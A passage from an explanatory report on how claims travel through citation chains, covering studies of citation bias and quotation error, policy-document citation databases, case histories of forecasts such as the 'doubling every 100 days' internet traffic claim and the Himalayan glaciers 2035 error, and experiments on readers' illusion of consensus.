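To test how much the neglect of critical papers mattered, Greenberg built a simulated network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged any equivalent critical evidence available at the time. When he ran the ranking algorithm again, five of the six neglected papers ranked as authorities alongside the supportive ones. This result follows partly from the simulation's design, because the algorithm ranks papers by their citations and the neglected papers now had many more. But the experiments were the same in both networks, which indicates that the one-sided ranking came from authors' choices about what to cite.

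### Facts made by citation

Some statements in the network came to be accepted as fact without any experiment to support them. Greenberg calls this "invention" and thinks it can be deliberate or careless. The table gives an example of each form of invention that depends on how one paper uses another.

| What the cited source contained | How a later paper used it | Greenberg's term |
|---|---|---|
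| No β amyloid or precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two | As confirmation that the precursor is present in patients' muscle | Citation diversion |
| A suggestion that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease | As proof that the deposits appear before other damage | Citation transmutation |
| Nothing about which change comes first | As support for the claim that changes in the precursor come first | Dead-end citation |
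| A short conference abstract | As a full paper | Back door invention |

Three papers contained the diverted citations in the first row. Over the next ten years, these three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

The second and third rows concern a claim about timing, which matters because a protein that appears early is a better candidate for a cause than one that appears late. Greenberg found 27 papers that presented early build-up as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 citations to support it. Nine of the 37 citations were to papers that did not address timing. One paper stated that its authors' "previous studies demonstrated" the order of events and cited three of them. Two had only proposed that order as a hypothesis, and the third did not mention the precursor coming first.

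Back door invention, in which a paper cites a conference abstract as if it were a full article, is harder to spot. Conference abstracts usually give few details of methods and data, and journals print them in supplements with distinctive page numbers. One reference omitted the supplement number and the letter before the page number, so the abstract looked like an ordinary article. Greenberg counted 17 such citations in seven papers. He also describes title invention, in which a paper's title states an experimental result but the paper reports no such experiment, so anyone who sees only the reference list will believe that it does.

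### The same patterns in grant applications

Grant applications resemble policy documents more than journal articles do, because they are written to persuade officials to spend money. Greenberg used freedom of information law to request 27 research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Of their 23 citations to primary data on the claim, 20 were to supportive papers, two presented a critical paper as if it supported the claim, and only one presented critical evidence as critical.

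In one proposal, the researchers cited two papers for the early build-up of the precursor, which they wrote justified their focus on β amyloid. The first paper presented early build-up only as a hypothesis. The second called it likely, based on the first. The officials who read the proposal therefore saw a hypothesis presented as a fact with two sources, although the second source relied on the first.

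All nine proposals had won funding, and Greenberg had no rejected ones to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether the distorted citations helped win it. The nine also seemed to be the most relevant of the 27, so they may not be typical.

The study has other limitations. Greenberg chose a claim in his own specialty and classified most of the statements himself, though he acknowledges that reasonable people can read a sentence differently. He did no experiments to test the claim, so β amyloid may in fact injure muscle, even though the literature supporting that claim cited evidence very selectively.

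### How often citations are wrong

A study of one claim cannot show how common the same citation faults are elsewhere. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives a fairly good estimate for medicine as a whole. It combines 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical texts with the sources cited for them. In this research, a "quotation" is any statement attributed to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

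Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9 percent of quotations are wrong in some way. About half of these, or 8.0 percent of all quotations, are major errors, usually meaning that the source does not support the statement at all. Their examples come from the first study of the subject, in 1985. In a major error, a paper cited a source for a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, but the source never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor one, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" was misquoted as 42 patients.

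The rate varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent wrong, or from 2 to 26 percent for major errors alone. Greenberg's figure of 24 percent for dead-end citations for the claim about timing is therefore high but within this range. Prestige is a poor guide to accuracy, since more frequently cited journals had only slightly fewer errors and citation frequency explained less than a tenth of the variation.

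There is no sign of improvement since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4 percent, and the same two researchers put it at 16.9 percent in 2025, but the difference comes from how they counted. Authors often cite one reference several times, and some studies gave only the number of references. For the newer estimate, Baethge and Jergas assumed that each reference in those studies supported about 1.56 statements, which increased the total number of statements and so lowered the share that were wrong. When they applied the new method to the 28 older studies, the result was 17.0 percent, so a report that cited the two published figures as proof of progress would be wrong.

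These rates leave out citation bias, because an author who cites only favourable papers but describes them correctly makes no quotation error. The studies also mostly examined original research articles, and seldom reviews or reports published outside journals.

One exception, *The accuracy and accessibility of cited evidence* (Hui, Sheridan Rains and colleagues, 2019), examined government documents directly. The team compared 236 factual statements from ten British policy documents on mental health with their sources. They found major errors in 19.1 percent and minor errors in 21.2 percent, so about three in five statements were accurate. The most common minor error was generalising too far from the source, much as the invented agency report turned parcels in Denver into parcels in American cities. The team also rated 7.6 percent of the references as dead ends, which often led to leaflets,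 fact sheets, opinion articles or other policy documents.

This study was small and covered one field. One reviewer checked all the statements, and another checked a third of them. The sample included only documents with at least ten references to scientific articles, and the team discarded many others because they had no references. The study is also one of the 46 in the meta-analysis, so it should not count as separate evidence that quotation errors are common.

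Even modest error rates add up along a chain. The invented drone forecast passed through four links. If each link independently had an 8 percent chance of a major error, about 72 percent of such chains would have none. At the 19.1 percent rate that Hui and colleagues found, about 43 percent would have none. These figures are only a rough guide, because some institutions are more careful than others and real errors are therefore unlikely to be independent.

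### What software can find in 17.5 million documents

Millions of policy documents are too many to check by hand, so researchers count references using the Overton index. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, covers the 17.5 million documents in the index in June 2025. Overton's software had detected references to scholarship in 7.7 percent of them and to other policy documents in 10.6 percent.

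Citation rates differed widely between types of publisher. Governments produced 85.7 percent of the documents, but only 4.7 percent of government documents had a detected reference to scholarship and 7.4 percent had one to another policy document. For think tanks, the figures were 31.0 and 38.0 percent. Documents on politics and law were more likely to cite other policy documents than research, whereas those on health and the economy cited a good deal of research.

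Some of the 92 percent of policy documents with no recorded citations to research may still cite it, because a reference counts only if Overton's software can find and match it. The software first looks for text that resembles a reference. For scholarship, it then searches for the title, year and publication in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles and some other works. For policy documents, it searches Overton's own index. The software tends to leave out doubtful matches to avoid recording false references, even if that means missing real ones.

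Each step loses some references. Many local journals do not use DOIs, and the software works best on references in Western styles, which may be why Japanese documents seem to cite so little. Overton has few documents from before 2009, so the software cannot match most references to older reports. The database also holds more possible matches for a recent document's references than for an old one's. References between policy documents would therefore appear to become more common over time even if citation habits did not change.

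The share also depends on which documents are in the index. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 14.5 percent of the 2.73 million documents in Overton in June 2020 had a detected reference to scholarship. Five years later, the index was more than six times as large and the share had fallen by about half. Murat and colleagues think the growing proportion of government documents may partly explain the drop, and they leave open whether officials now use less research.

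For speculative claims, the most serious gap is at the beginning of the chain. The drone founder's talk has no DOI and is not in a policy index, so the software would not link the think-tank paper to it, and the paper would look like the root source. The database could show the agency's link to that paper if a footnote gave the title. The software would have nothing to match when a witness mentions "the founder of a drone company" without naming a document, or when a committee print attributes the forecast to "experts". At best, the database would show one of the four links.

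Research on computing may also reach policy documents less often than other research. Fang and colleagues examined more than 18 million scientific publications with DOIs from 2010 to 2019. Policy documents had cited about 12 percent of those in the social sciences and humanities, but less than 1 percent of those in mathematics and computer science. Much of the work in mathematics and computer science has no obvious bearing on policy, so the low figure does not necessarily reflect neglect.

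### Where American officials get their science

Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, used an earlier version of the Overton index to study whose documents government bodies cite. Their data covered about 1.8 million American documents from 1998 to 2021. Cited documents with no references to scientific publications usually came from another part of government, while those with at least one came most often from think tanks. Think tanks produced close to 58 percent of the documents cited in Congress that referred to science.

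Think tanks were the top source in 13 of 17 policy areas but in only 8 of 22 scientific fields, although those eight fields accounted for more than half of the citations.

The study also sets a low bar by requiring only one scientific reference. A hundred-page report that cites a single scientific article counts as based on science, and so does every citation to that report. An agency could cite the report for a forecast that came from a conference talk, even though the article is about something else. The study can therefore show that officials often get documents that cite science from think tanks, but not that the claims they take from those documents have scientific support.

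The researchers also compared congressional committee documents under Democratic and Republican control. In the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50 percent higher under Democrats, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20 percent lower. In the Senate, the odds of citing a left-leaning think tank were nearly 40 percent higher under Democrats, but the estimate for right-leaning think tanks was too uncertain to show a difference. The evidence that committees favour their political allies is therefore good for the House but incomplete for the Senate.

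Think tanks also mostly cite their own side. Left-leaning ones cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning ones cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. This difference may partly reflect the sample, in which researchers classed 72 think tanks as left-leaning and only 49 as right-leaning. But the left-leaning group did become more insular over the two decades, while the right-leaning group showed no clear trend. When several allied think tanks give a committee the same number, they may therefore have taken it from one another.

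### Science as a bridge, or as a disguise

In what looks like a more encouraging pattern, Kim and colleagues found that a think-tank document and the document it cited were less likely to come from the same political camp when both referred to scientific publications. The effect was stronger when the publications were among the most cited in their fields. It also remained when the researchers compared citations made by the same think tank, so it does not merely reflect a difference between scholarly and partisan institutes.

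However, both left and right mainly turned to organisations without a clear political leaning, such as the research institute RAND, and were not necessarily citing each other more. The researchers also cannot tell whether using science reduces partisanship or whether people cite more science on less partisan topics. In a May 2026 draft, Kim and colleagues wrote that science appeared to have a moderating influence. By August they had changed this to a more cautious claim, that science was linked to lower polarisation, although claims more often lose hedges than gain them.

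A second group of researchers used a language model to check whether policy documents correctly describe the scientific articles they cite. *Scientific Misinterpretation and Information Laundering in U.S. Policy*, presented at the American Sociological Association's annual meeting in August 2026, found that think tanks were nearly twice as likely to misinterpret an article as governments or intergovernmental organisations were. The misreadings tended to suit the think tank's policy position and disproportionately involved articles in the most prestigious journals. Government documents were then more likely to cite the misreadings, a process the researchers call information laundering.

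Only an abstract of this work is public. It reports that a second analysis of a larger sample found the same patterns, but it gives no sample sizes or error rates and does not explain how the researchers checked the language model's judgements. Without error rates, "nearly twice as likely" could mean nearly 4 percent against 2, or nearly 40 percent against 20. A government reader could usually trust a think tank's account of a scientific article if the lower figures were right, but trusting it without checking would be reckless if the higher ones were.

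The researchers also describe the misreadings as strategic, but a misreading that supports an institute's policy position can be an honest mistake, since people tend to check results less carefully when they welcome them.

A study by Kim and colleagues suggests another possible explanation for the finding that governments prefer misreadings. It found that government bodies rely on think tanks especially when the think tanks' documents refer to highly cited science. If think tanks also misread articles from prestigious journals more often, officials could cite more misreadings just because they are drawn to documents with impressive references. Ruling this out would require comparing accurate and inaccurate accounts of articles from the same journals, and the abstract that reports the preference for misreadings doesn't mention such a comparison.

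The findings of both studies can be true, although they seem to disagree about whether a scientific citation is a good sign. Kim and colleagues recorded whether a document cited science but not what it said about that science, a limit they acknowledge. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning institute cite the same article from a leading journal and the same RAND report, and each misrepresents the article in the direction it prefers. By Kim and colleagues' measures, both institutes would look less partisan because they used science and cited a neutral source. A language model that compared the institutes' texts with the article would find an error in each.

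Think tanks were least likely to keep to their own political camp when the documents involved cited highly influential research, but misreadings were especially common for articles in highly cited journals. The two studies may not describe the same citations, since influential articles don't always appear in influential journals. Until someone measures partisanship and accuracy in the same documents, a reference to a famous journal is weak evidence that a policy paper is balanced or accurate.

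### What a citation count leaves out

A count also treats all citations alike, although authors cite research for background, to credit earlier work or to disagree with it, as well as to support a claim. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of 885 policy documents in which only about a third of the references to scholarship supported a policy claim and roughly another third summarised research findings. Greenberg could separate these uses because he read the sentence around each citation.

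*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, lists three official publications from May 2025 to April 2026 that relied partly on research that did not exist. South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI after journalists found problems with at least six of its 67 academic citations. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency were incorrect. Software that matches references to a registry would probably drop most invented ones, because there is no real work to match. The document's reference list would then appear slightly shorter, and anyone looking only at the totals would have no reason to suspect a problem.

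None of these studies isolates technology forecasts. Overton's categories come closest. Its software places 44 percent of indexed documents under science and technology, but that category could include both a forecast about AI and a safety rule for lifts. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Hui and colleagues separated predictions from statements about the present. The error rates from medicine may be too high or too low for forecasts, since someone who repeats a forecast may be relying only on a remark that listeners remember differently, rather than on a published result such as a medical trial.

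Greenberg's method could still work for a forecast if someone traced the spoken and unpublished sources by hand. The main difficulty would be deciding what to use in place of primary data. Ten papers in the myositis network reported examinations of patients' muscle, and Greenberg could measure how far the later literature had strayed from them. For a forecast, the nearest equivalent is the reasoning in the root source. The invented figure of 30 percent of parcels has no reasoning behind it, so a map of its citations would contain no equivalent of primary data.

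## Technology forecasts traced through government reports and hearings

A few forecasts rest on the equivalent of primary data, a number that somebody was measuring at the time or could calculate afterwards.

*The Emerging Digital Economy*, an April 1998 report by the U.S. Department of Commerce, states on page 2, "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." The sentence describes past growth, but telephone companies and investors used it as a forecast when deciding how much cable to lay. It was an extreme forecast, because traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year.

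### Internet traffic and one company's word

The department includes an endnote for the claim on page 2 but doesn't name the source in the text. On page 8, it attributes the same claim to UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom and one of the largest operators of the long-distance links known as the internet backbone. So a company's estimate of its own booming market appears as plain fact in the introduction, the part most people read.

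Both endnotes lead to a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, which sold software for storing copies of web pages closer to their readers. This software was worth more when networks were crowded. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, 2002), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the white paper quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, who warned of a "capacity crunch" and estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days. When the department published its report, the Associated Press credited the 100-day figure to the government.

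| Date | Document | Wording | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Inktomi white paper | Network traffic is doubling every 100 days | Mike O'Dell of UUNET |
| April 1998 | Department of Commerce, page 8 | UUNET "estimates that Internet traffic doubles every 100 days" | Inktomi |
| April 1998 | Department of Commerce, page 2 | "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days" | Inktomi, in an endnote |
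| April 1998 | Associated Press | Traffic "is doubling every 100 days" | "the government" |
| September 2002 | Dreazen | Internet traffic "doubles every 100 days" | The Commerce Department |

The last row comes from the article that did the most to expose the claim. Dreazen quotes the sentence on page 8 without its opening, where the department credits UUNET, though he explains later in the article that WorldCom was the department's only source. Another check of the claim, TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* (2003), misidentifies the department's source as a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power. That interview, cited in endnote 88, concerns online car buying.

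The Inktomi paper may not be the original source. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* mentions an industry association's report that traced the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997. According to Sidak's *The Failure of Good Intentions* (2003), the release described traffic as "almost doubling every quarter". Sidak says the claim first appeared in 1996, citing Dreazen, but Dreazen's article gives 1997. The citations end at statements by one company, and nobody has published the measurements O'Dell was relying on. The Inktomi paper was no longer on the web by 2010, when Odlyzko offered copies to a mailing list of network engineers in *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010).

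The people involved also disagree about what he had measured. Dreazen's informants told him that UUNET routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom conceded in 2002 that traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, and said that the number had always referred to capacity. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who spent years on the question, agrees that from about 1997 to 2001 the company's executives mostly meant capacity, and only UUNET's. By the end of 2000, O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold. But Yu (2010), who had worked at UUNET, remembered the claim as describing the company's traffic, based on figures from a limited period, and thought it unfair to accuse anyone of deliberately misleading the public. On either account, the number described only UUNET's network but came to be applied to the whole internet.

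### What the traffic measurements showed

In October 1998, six months after the Commerce report, Coffman and Odlyzko disputed it by name in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. They worked at AT&T, a rival of WorldCom, and had little data because most companies kept their traffic figures secret. So they started from the public exchange points where networks pass data to one another, which carried about 1,200 terabytes in December 1997. They guessed that half of all backbone traffic never left its own provider and that 40 percent of the rest went through private connections. That left 30 percent for the public exchange points, which implied a total of about 4,000 terabytes a month. As a rough check, they estimated from the habits of 20 million home modem users that the total should be at least 2,000 terabytes.

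The guesses could easily make the total wrong by a factor of two. They affect the growth rate less, because a share cancels out of the calculation if it stays constant. Traffic through the exchange points had been growing by about 100 percent a year.

Coffman and Odlyzko later published estimates for the whole decade in *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The last column below shows what doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996 would have produced.

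| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | With a doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

From the end of 1994 to the end of 1996, traffic grew about 92-fold, doubling every 112 days. O'Dell's figure was close to the truth for those two years, when web browsers and flat-rate access brought the public online. It had been out of date for over a year when the department printed it, and by 2000 the claim was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

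Simple arithmetic could have shown that Internet traffic was not doubling every three months. In *Internet growth* (2000), Odlyzko calculated that if it had done so since 1994, each of 500 million users, a generous estimate, would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people had modems that could handle only 28,000 bits per second. Odlyzko also listed other analysts whose estimates were far below the popular figure. Not all of these estimates were independent of his own, since a study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey that put growth near 100 percent had partly used his work with Coffman.

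The correction made little difference at first. Sidak lists Vice President Al Gore, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Secretary of Commerce among those who repeated the claim. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Two years later he told Dreazen that the markets had swallowed the idea "lock, stock and barrel".

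In 2010 Odlyzko asked network veterans what they had believed at the time, and summarised their answers for the same mailing list. Those at large providers were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, because they could see the traffic that UUNET exchanged with them. They didn't say so publicly. Some didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and others found the claim useful when asking their own managers for money. One provider, Genuity, feared that if it admitted to slower growth, people would think it was losing customers. AT&T's internet division was still telling customers at the end of 2000 that traffic grew tenfold a year, and its managers had never heard of Coffman and Odlyzko's research, which was done at AT&T.

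According to TaoSecurity, Odlyzko put the money wasted on unnecessary networks at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere. How much of this waste the claim caused is hard to establish. Sidak, whom several telecommunications companies had hired to analyse WorldCom's collapse, blames WorldCom's statements for much of the overbuilding. But he also describes how engineers learned to send over a hundred channels down a fibre that had once carried two, which would have left a glut of capacity even if everyone had known the true growth rate.

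### The internet's share of American electricity

The next claim had a much better root source, in that anyone could read the calculation. In May 1999 the Greening Earth Society, a group created by a coal suppliers' association, published *The Internet Begins with Coal* by Mark Mills, an energy consultant. Mills estimated that the internet used about 8 percent of American electricity, and that computers and related equipment of all kinds used about 13 percent. Later that month Mills and Peter Huber presented the argument in *Forbes* under the headline "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", and suggested that half the electricity grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade.

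In February 2000 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "Kyoto and the Internet". Mills testified, and so did Joseph Romm, a former Energy Department official who argued that the internet was saving energy. The printed record contains both Mills's claim and Romm's objection, so a writer could accurately cite the hearing for the 8 percent figure without mentioning Romm. That September George W. Bush, then running for president, used the figure in a speech on energy policy.

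By then the recalculation had been public for months. In December 1999, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, had replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements where they had any. For example, Mills had allowed about 1,000 watts for a typical computer and its accessories, but an ordinary machine and monitor used less than 200. The corrected total was about one eighth of his, or roughly 1 percent of American electricity use. A fuller study by the same laboratory in 2001 put all office and network equipment at about 2 percent, or about 3 percent including telephone equipment and electronics factories.

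These percentages measure different things, so they are easy to misuse. The 1 percent is based on Mills's own definition of the internet and better numbers, so it is comparable to his 8 percent, while the 3 percent is comparable to his 13 percent. Someone who compared the 3 percent with the 8 percent would wrongly conclude that Mills was off by a factor of less than three.

Koomey told the National Association of Science Writers that the dispute led him to look at other energy statistics (NASW, 2002). In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) recommend checking a number by settling what it covers, examining the data behind it, and then asking whether the conclusion follows. They also trace a citation chain with help from its original author, the engineer Jane Clemmensen. In 1989 she needed a rough estimate of what power quality problems, such as voltage surges and dips,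 cost American manufacturers. A quality expert had written that manufacturers spent up to 25 cents of every sales dollar on quality problems of all types. Clemmensen assumed that 1.5 to 3 cents of this was due to electricity, multiplied by sales of $853.6 billion, and got $12.8 billion to $25.6 billion a year. She acknowledged that a proper study would treat each industry separately.

Newspapers and companies selling equipment quoted only the top of the range, as $25 billion or $26 billion. They often credited it to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, because Clemmensen had been its contractor. Later authors used $25 billion as the cost of all unreliable power to the whole economy, including blackouts, which she had left out. EPRI then published a figure of $50 billion, explaining that it had allowed for inflation. But American consumer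 prices rose by only about half between 1987 and 2000, which accounts for roughly $13 billion of the increase. Clemmensen, by then Jane Thornton, co-wrote *Sorry, Wrong Number*.

Clemmensen's original guess covered only one kind of problem in one sector, so the total cost of bad power to the economy could well have been higher than $25 billion, but the later authors had no evidence either way.

Mills's forecast, unlike his estimate, specified a date. A decade later, Koomey calculated that data centres used about 2 percent of American electricity in 2010. That figure excludes home computers and much of the network, but it is far below the half that Mills had forecast. Mills went on to make similar claims, including one that an iPhone used more electricity than a refrigerator once the network behind it was counted. In *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Koomey complains about the attention this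 claim received and wants reporters to warn the public about "serial obfuscators". He had been arguing with Mills for well over a decade by then and was not neutral, but his corrections rest on measurements that others can repeat. Disputes over how much energy a chatbot query uses have since raised many of the same questions about what to count.

### Nine out of ten Americans

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere sends out an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a very wide area. Congress set up the EMP Commission in 2000 to study the danger. People often cite the commission as saying that such an attack could kill 90 percent of Americans within a year.

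The 90 percent figure entered the congressional record on July 10, 2008, at a hearing of the House Armed Services Committee. Representative Roscoe Bartlett told the witness, commission chairman William Graham, about William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which Bartlett had read before publication. In the novel, a missile launched from a ship shuts down the country's infrastructure, and a year later 90 percent of the population is dead. Bartlett asked Graham whether this was realistic.

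"We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied. He added that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, and that about 30 million, or ten percent, could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

Graham in effect reasoned that, without electricity, the United States could support about as many people as it had in 1860, or about 31 million. This assumes that the power stays off everywhere for a year and that hardly any help arrives. The 1860 figure could also be too high or too low, because Americans then had horses and knew how to farm, while Americans now have better seeds and a good deal of stored grain. Forstchen, a historian, had chosen his death toll for a story. The commission itself warned in its 2004 and 2008 reports that many people could die, but it did not estimate what share of the population would.

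Later texts left out the novel. In March 2017 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, and Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, published an article in *The Hill* titled "How North Korea could kill 90 percent of Americans", and credited the commission with the warning. That October, Graham and Pry told a House subcommittee that a long national blackout could kill up to 90 percent of Americans within a year. Their statement added the qualifier "up to", but a reader could not tell from it that the number started as a congressman's question about a work of fiction.

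There is some basis for crediting the commission, since its chairman had said "we". But he was agreeing with a figure under questioning, which is quite different from a commission publishing an estimate with its methods. The citation chain goes back to Graham's few sentences and the plot of Forstchen's novel, and neither is backed by a published calculation.

The claim could still be true in the circumstances it assumes, and there is some evidence about how likely those are. In 2019 EPRI published a three-year study of how a high-altitude explosion would affect the grid. Its engineers expected a regional blackout in the worst cases, but did not expect the whole national grid to fail. Advocates of stronger protection rejected the study's assumptions as too mild. Electricity companies fund EPRI and would have to pay for that protection. Neither side has produced an estimate of deaths that others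 could check.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

A famous chain of this kind came from climate science. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for the world's governments, published a chapter on Asia. The chapter stated that if Himalayan glaciers kept shrinking at the present rate, the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". It cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF for this claim.

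WWF had relied on a 1999 news item in *New Scientist*, based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. WWF credited the 2035 date to a working group that Hasnain chaired, but the group's report contains no such date. The IPCC's wording is even closer to an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*, which also said that glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. The IPCC chapter included these figures too. They seem to come from a 1996 report in which the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov gave them for all glaciers outside the polar regions, with the year as 2350. Himalayan glaciers cover only a small fraction of 500,000 square kilometres, so anyone who knew the region should have noticed the error.

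Reviewers queried the passage during the IPCC's review of the chapter, but the date stayed in. When an Indian government paper challenged such alarming accounts in November 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Graham Cogley, a Canadian glaciologist, and three colleagues then traced the citations and published the result in *Science*. They calculated that the ice would have had to melt 25 times as fast after 1999 as it had in the previous four decades. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied.

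The date was wrong, but the glaciers are shrinking, and the evidence for their retreat never depended on that date. In 2019 a large assessment of the region projected that at least a third of the ice would be gone by 2100 even if the world held warming to 1.5 °C.

### When a correction reaches the document

In all three technology cases and the glacier case, somebody eventually looked up the sources, but what happened afterwards was very different. The IPCC put its retraction of the 2035 date on record with the report itself, so a writer who wants to cite the date now has to ignore that retraction. In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national academies of science, to examine the panel's procedures. By 2011 the IPCC had adopted a formal process for handling suspected errors, tightened its rules on sources that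 had not been peer-reviewed, and given its review editors clearer responsibility for ensuring that authors addressed reviewers' comments.

The Commerce Department had no such procedure for its traffic figure. Its web version of the introduction, *emerging digital economy*, still contained the uncorrected sentence in a copy archived in October 2012. Coffman and Odlyzko had published their correction in an online journal that few investors read. In the electricity dispute, the correction at least came from a government laboratory and concerned a calculation that readers could see, so journalists had someone to contact. The commission never printed the EMP figure, so there may be nothing to retract.

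Access to data also mattered. Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the internet backbone and published its traffic, so a false growth rate could hardly have lasted long. Once private companies took over, they treated the figures as trade secrets. CAIDA, a research group that studies internet traffic, noted that the true growth rate took five years to emerge because providers would not release their numbers. Michael Copps, an FCC commissioner, told a Senate committee in January 2003 that the agency had relied "perhaps too much on self-reported industry data". Koomey's task was easier because anyone can measure a computer's electricity use with a power meter.

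Errors also persist unless someone wants them corrected. The IPCC had opponents who searched its report for mistakes, and its reputation depended on the report having none. During the telecommunications boom, the companies, banks and investors had no reason to question the growth figure, as the analyst Scott Cleland says in Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix*. Opponents do read endnotes, but they pick targets for political reasons and may treat one wrong date as proof that everything around it is wrong.

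### Cases chosen because they failed

People know about these chains because they went wrong in a way that attracted attention, so they cannot show how often chains go wrong. Suppose government reports in some decade contain 1,000 technology forecasts taken from other documents, and ten become notorious. The failure rate could be 1 percent if those are the only bad ones, or 60 percent if most bad forecasts are too dull for anybody to trace. Koomey and colleagues openly selected for errors, setting out to present four numbers that were "either misleading or wrong".

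The selection of cases also distorts the picture of how chains fail. Researchers can reconstruct a chain only if its documents survive, so the cases overrepresent printed reports relative to briefings and telephone calls. They also overrepresent measurable claims, because an error has to be demonstrable before it becomes a scandal. All the cases here concern numbers that were too high or dates that were too early. Forecasts that were too cautious may have passed along equally weak chains, but an underestimate of internet growth would not have left unused cable in the ground for reporters to write about.

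Good estimates would need a different design, in which researchers draw forecasts at random from official documents, preferably before anyone knows the outcomes, and trace each with equal effort, including those that come true. They could then compare well-sourced forecasts with badly sourced ones to see how well the quality of the citation chain predicts whether a forecast comes true.

Such a sample would include some poorly supported forecasts that turned out to be accurate. A few pages after the traffic claim, the Commerce Department reported that "some experts" believed a billion people might be online by 2005. Its endnote cites a prediction by Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, that there would be a billion users as early as 2000, and a book with a similar figure from a consulting firm. The department acknowledged there that others found 2000 too optimistic, and concluded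 that a billion by 2005 "could therefore be possible", without showing a calculation for the five extra years. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that keeps such statistics, now puts the number of internet users in 2005 at just over a billion.

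## Experiments on readers and on encyclopedia entries

During the telecommunications boom, an investor could have read the claim about internet traffic in a government report and a wire story, and heard it from the Vice President. All three got it from one company, and few investors could have known that. Psychologists have given readers an easier task, in which they can see that the reports share a source, but many readers still count each report as separate evidence.

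### Four articles and one expert

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, each with 240 American adults. In the first, people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting that the economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not, and each article cited a different expert. A second group read the same mix, but the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

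Someone who counts experts should treat the second and third cases alike, because both contain one optimist and one pessimist. But people who read the four copies ended up 13 points above the third group and only 2 points below the people who read four separate experts, a gap small enough to be chance. The result held even among readers who later picked out every expert correctly from a list, so overlooking the names doesn't explain it.

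The table gives the results of all five experiments, in points of agreement above the group that read one article on each side.

| What people read | Four independent sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News articles on Japan's economy, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
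| News articles on Japan's economy, counting only people who had called independent sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

The student essays were meant to rule out the possibility that readers were relying on the writers to have checked the expert. Readers might assume that journalists do this, but students writing to an assignment are in no position to check an economic forecast. All the essays in favour of the tax also contained the same six facts, so repeating them added no information.

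Two results are less clear than the averages suggest. When Yousif and colleagues asked about the sources first and then left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, participants did give copies somewhat less weight than independent sources, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, half the participants had said beforehand that independent sources were more believable. The 6-point gap in their ratings was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only about 80 people and could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

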